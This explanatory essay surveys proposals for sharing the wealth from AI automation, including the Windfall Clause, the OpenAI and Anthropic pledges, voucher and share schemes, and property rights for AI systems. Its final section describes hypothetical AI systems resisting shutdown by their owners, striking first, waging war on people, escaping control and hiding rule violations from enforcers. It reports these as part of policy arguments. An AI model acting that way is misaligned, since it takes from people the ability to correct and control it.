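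Trammell and Patel suggest letting some banks invest ordinary deposits more freely, with stronger government deposit insurance. Savers could then benefit from private companies' growth without having to judge the companies themselves. But the banks would keep part of the gains while taxpayers covered the worst losses. In the 1980s, American savings banks with insured deposits and looser rules made reckless investments, and their failure cost taxpayers more than $120 billion. Private investment funds avoid this problem but often charge high fees. If an investment returned 10 per cent a year, an annual fee of 3 percentage points would reduce an investor's final savings by about 42 per cent over 20 years.

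Governments could also push companies to list on a stock exchange sooner. In the US, a private company must publish detailed accounts if it has more than a set number of registered shareholders. Congress raised that limit from 500 to 2,000 in 2012 and could lower it again. Trammell and Patel also propose taxing listed and private companies at different rates, or easing the rules for listed ones. Easier rules might attract more companies, but small investors rely on the current rules to find out what they are buying.

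An extreme case is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposal to merge the world's leading AI projects into a few huge listed companies, or even one, and regulate them like electricity suppliers. Anyone with savings could buy a share, but whoever ran the merged company would have enormous power. Wider access to shares would not help families with no money to invest.

### Making the rich spend

Trammell and Patel's minimum spending rule would slow the growth of the largest fortunes, but the required rate would have to rise with returns. If a fortune earns 20 per cent a year in an economy that grows by 15 per cent, spending 5 per cent of it each year only keeps its share of the economy constant. Spending 10 per cent would halve that share in about 16 years. The 5 per cent minimum for American foundations would therefore do little in a fast-growing automated economy.

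The rich could also evade the rule by spending on things that are really investments, such as research. Even genuine consumption might not help people without capital, because when a billionaire buys a yacht that robots built, the money goes to the robots' owners. The rule would spread ownership much more effectively if it counted gifts of shares to poorer people as spending, but then it would work much like a tax whose payers choose the recipients.

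### A share of computing power

In 2024 Sam Altman suggested a "universal basic compute", in which everyone would receive part of a future AI model's computing power to use, sell or donate. In Restrepo's model, a person's wage depends on the computing power needed to replace her, so this allotment would give her some of the resource that could replace her work.

However, a physical chip would be a poor inheritance. If it lost 30 per cent of its value each year, only 17 per cent would remain after five years. An allotment would therefore have to be a right to a share of each year's computing power, and its owner would depend on the data centres to keep supplying it.

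The allotments could also be very small at first. By Restrepo's figures, an equal share of the world's computing power in 2023 would have given each person about an eighty-thousandth of even the lowest estimate of a human brain's computing power. The total has grown since then, but it would have to grow enormously before an equal share could replace a salary.

### The Windfall Clause

Companies could promise part of their future profits before they know whether they will earn them. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed a contract under which AI companies would give away a rising share of extremely large profits. The longer version that the Future of Humanity Institute published in 2020 defines profits as income before income tax. The share rises at thresholds that depend on gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The dollar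 amounts below assume a gross world product of about $120 trillion.

| Profit as a share of gross world product | Annual profit | Share of profit within this band that the company gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | None |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

A company that earned $200 billion would owe only $800 million. The Future of Life Institute notes that even the world's most profitable company falls hundreds of billions of dollars short of the 1 per cent threshold.

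O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company that makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion. Under the clause, it would owe 1 per cent of the profit between $268 billion and $2.68 trillion, and 20 per cent of the rest. The total is about $488 billion, which is about a tenth of its profit, or roughly $49 for each of 10 billion people. The clause could pay for useful work but could not, on its own, support people who had lost their wages.

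American company directors have to act in their company's interest, but judges assess a decision by what the directors knew when they made it. For a company with a 1 per cent chance of earning that windfall, the promise would have an expected cost of about $649 million today, roughly 60 per cent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. With a 20 per cent chance, the expected cost would be $13 billion. Companies therefore have the strongest reason to sign while success still seems unlikely.

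Enforcement is the weakest part of the proposal. O'Keefe and colleagues leave its design to later work and worry about loopholes and clever accounting. A company could, for example, keep its reported profits low for years by spending heavily on research. Someone would also need the right to inspect the company's accounts and sue. A contract could give that right to a trust like the Windfall Trust, a fund that would belong to everyone on Earth, which the Future of Life Institute has been studying.

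Investors might prefer companies that had not signed the pledge. To reassure them, a company could give the charity share options, or a claim ranking behind those of new investors, but this would make the charity's income less certain. If all the leading companies signed, none would be at a disadvantage. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, a 2021 model of competing AI developers, found that firms would rarely want to withdraw their support. In the model, the pledge also reduces the prize for winning the race, so companies have less reason to take risks with safety.

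O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a tax might be better overall. But their clause needs only the companies' agreement, not a majority of voters, and it could pay people in countries that have no AI companies to tax. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* objects that the clause shares out wealth only after a few companies have captured it. It argues instead for giving people wide opportunities to benefit from AI from the start.

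### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

OpenAI once had something close to a windfall clause. From 2019, it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that was to go to its parent charity. OpenAI removed these limits when it restructured in October 2025, before the charity had received any money from them.

The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, instead received about 26 per cent of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. It will get more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. It also appoints the company's directors, and it has committed $25 billion to health research and protection against the risks of AI. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who can take charities to court, negotiated conditions before allowing the restructuring. The foundation must use its wealth for its charitable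 purpose, but no member of the public owns a share of it or can demand a payment from it.

Anthropic's pledges come mostly from individuals. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all the company's co-founders had promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Employees have also pledged shares, and the company has agreed to match their donations. If the founders together owned a tenth of Anthropic, their pledge would cover 8 per cent of the company. They would choose who received the money, and poor families would have no legal claim to it.

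Anthropic separates control from profit in another way. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds special shares that let the trustees choose a majority of the directors, although the trustees have no financial stake in the company. This may help them put safety before profit, but it doesn't give the public any ownership of the company.

### Vouchers in Russia and Native shares in Alaska

Between 1992 and 1994, Russia gave nearly all its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. They could also sell the vouchers or hand them to an investment fund. Inflation had wiped out most families' savings, and many people sold their vouchers for less than $20. Some funds collapsed or cheated their investors. Within a few years, a small group of businessmen controlled much of Russian industry.

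But a ban on selling vouchers would not have prevented this, because insiders had better ways to acquire the companies. Managers and employees had received large stakes in their own companies on favourable terms, and managers often gained control of the employees' shares. In 1995 the government also gave well-connected bankers stakes in valuable oil and metal companies as security for loans that it never repaid.

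Alaska Native corporations show that a ban on selling shares can keep ownership within a group for decades. In 1971 Congress settled Alaska Natives' land claims by transferring 44 million acres and $962.5 million to new corporations that they would own. Most eligible people received 100 shares in a regional corporation. They could leave the shares to their heirs but could not sell them for 20 years. Congress later extended the ban indefinitely but let each corporation's shareholders vote to end it. Alaska Natives still own the corporations more than 50 years after the settlement.

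Under the ban, a shareholder can't sell her shares to pay for an operation or to punish bad managers. Some of the corporations came close to bankruptcy in the 1980s. Children born after the settlement got shares only if they inherited them or if existing shareholders voted to issue new ones, as they did at several corporations. If a country divided shares in its AI companies among everyone alive on a certain day and then banned their sale, it could create an underclass of people born after that day.

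In the 1990s the economist John Roemer proposed a system that would prevent poor people from selling their ownership of companies to the rich. Every young adult would receive an equal number of coupons for buying company shares, but nobody could exchange the coupons or shares for cash. When a shareholder died, her shares would return to the state, which would issue coupons to the next generation. Poor people might still secretly promise their dividends to a lender.

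Trammell and Patel suggest a related, if paternalistic, limit on how much capital people may spend each year, so that families without wages don't use up assets they will need forever.

### Should AI systems own property?

All these rules assume that the owners are people. Three proposals for AI systems would affect human ownership and control in different ways.

| Proposal | Who owns what AI systems earn | Who controls it |
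|---|---|---|
| Ban AI systems that can support themselves | Their human owners | Humans, if they can enforce the ban |
| Give AI systems property rights | AI systems, apart from what people gain through trade and taxes | AI systems, within limits set by law |
| Let AI systems run companies with human owners | The human owners | AI managers, unless the owners intervene |

Beren Millidge's proposed ban on self-supporting AI would still allow systems that do limited tasks, such as automating a business process or organising an event. Governments could require a human to approve AI decisions, or at least that people can inspect and control the systems. He cites nuclear power and genetic engineering as evidence that regulation can hold back an entire field.

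Millidge expects such a ban to fail eventually, because researchers, criminals or commercial pressure will produce self-supporting AI. He hopes that by then people and well-aligned AI will be able to stop any such system from gathering much power. In the very long run, he wants people to merge with AI so that they can compete. His ban would keep property in human hands for a while but would not spread it among more people.

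Courts could also be unsure who owns what an escaped AI system has earned. Property law usually assigns a thing to the person who made it, found it or owned what it came from. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) argues that AI able to copy itself and do business independently complicates these rules. The law can already give abandoned property a new owner, and courts might do the same with an escaped system's money if they could reach it.

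Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* begins with the danger of conflict between AI systems and their owners. If an AI system shares 40 per cent of its owner's goals and a replacement would share 80 per cent, the owner has a strong reason to switch off the first system, which therefore has a reason to resist. Each side may conclude that it should strike first, though both would be better off at peace. Threats of punishment do little to deter the system, because it already expects its owner to switch it off.

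One proposal would give AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue for harm, so that humans and AI systems would both gain more from trade than from war. In an example used to support it, a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each could therefore expect 40 per cent from fighting, and both would prefer a peaceful division that gave each of them more than that.

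That bargain becomes much worse for people as AI grows stronger. If AI had a 95 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy only 5 per cent of resources, it could expect to end up with about 90 per cent of the original resources by fighting. People could expect less than 5 per cent, so they might accept a peaceful division that gave them only slightly more. Property rights could therefore prevent a war and still leave people owning very little.

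Peace through trade also requires people to have something worth buying. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI system short of computer chips might hire people even if it could do every job better, because people don't need chips to live. But a system short of energy would have a reason to let them starve. In an online discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, one of its authors was asked whether AI systems with property rights would soon own everything, and replied that it depended partly on whether people kept an advantage in producing some goods.

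Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to AI systems' rights to stop the systems from using their property to become unbeatable. The law could forbid them to improve themselves without human oversight, to buy weapons or to invest in political influence, and could require them to record how they used computing power. A system with property would have something to lose if it broke these rules. But the richer it became, the better it could afford to hide violations or influence the people enforcing the rules.

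Goldstein and Salib also make an economic case for AI rights in Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*. They compare AI systems without rights to serfs, who had little reason to work hard or invent anything. They cite a study that found Russia's economy grew by nearly 18 per cent after it abolished serfdom. In their own example, AI systems with rights consume half of all resources, but faster growth eventually makes up for people's loss.

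If AI rights raised annual growth from 10 to 12 per cent but left people with half of the economy, it would take about 38 years for people to have as much as they would have had without those rights. If their share kept falling, they might never catch up. The comparison with serfs is also weak for well-aligned AI, which would work hard without needing property of its own.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a compromise that keeps humans as the legal owners. AI systems would run "A-corps", companies that could hold property, make contracts and go to court. Their human owners would have to register publicly. Every action would carry a digital certificate linking it to a particular company, so a victim could find out whom to sue even if hundreds of short-lived AI copies were involved. Owners could lose what they had invested, but usually nothing more.

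An owner could close the company and take all its money, so her property right would be real. But she might prefer to let a successful AI manager use some of the money for its own goals, as a kind of salary. Limited liability would also give her less reason to watch the manager. And nothing in the proposal would stop one person from owning thousands of A-corps.

Arbel and colleagues respond to the worry about gradual disempowerment by arguing that someone will receive the profits from automation in any case, probably a few AI companies. Governments could tax A-corps and distribute the money, and voters could limit the size of companies without a record of trustworthy behaviour. A response to Dwarkesh Patel's *Give AIs a Stake in the Future* questions whether voters would keep that power, since few groups, if any, have lost all their economic power and kept their political power. Pensioners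 are not a clear exception, because many own homes and have savings.
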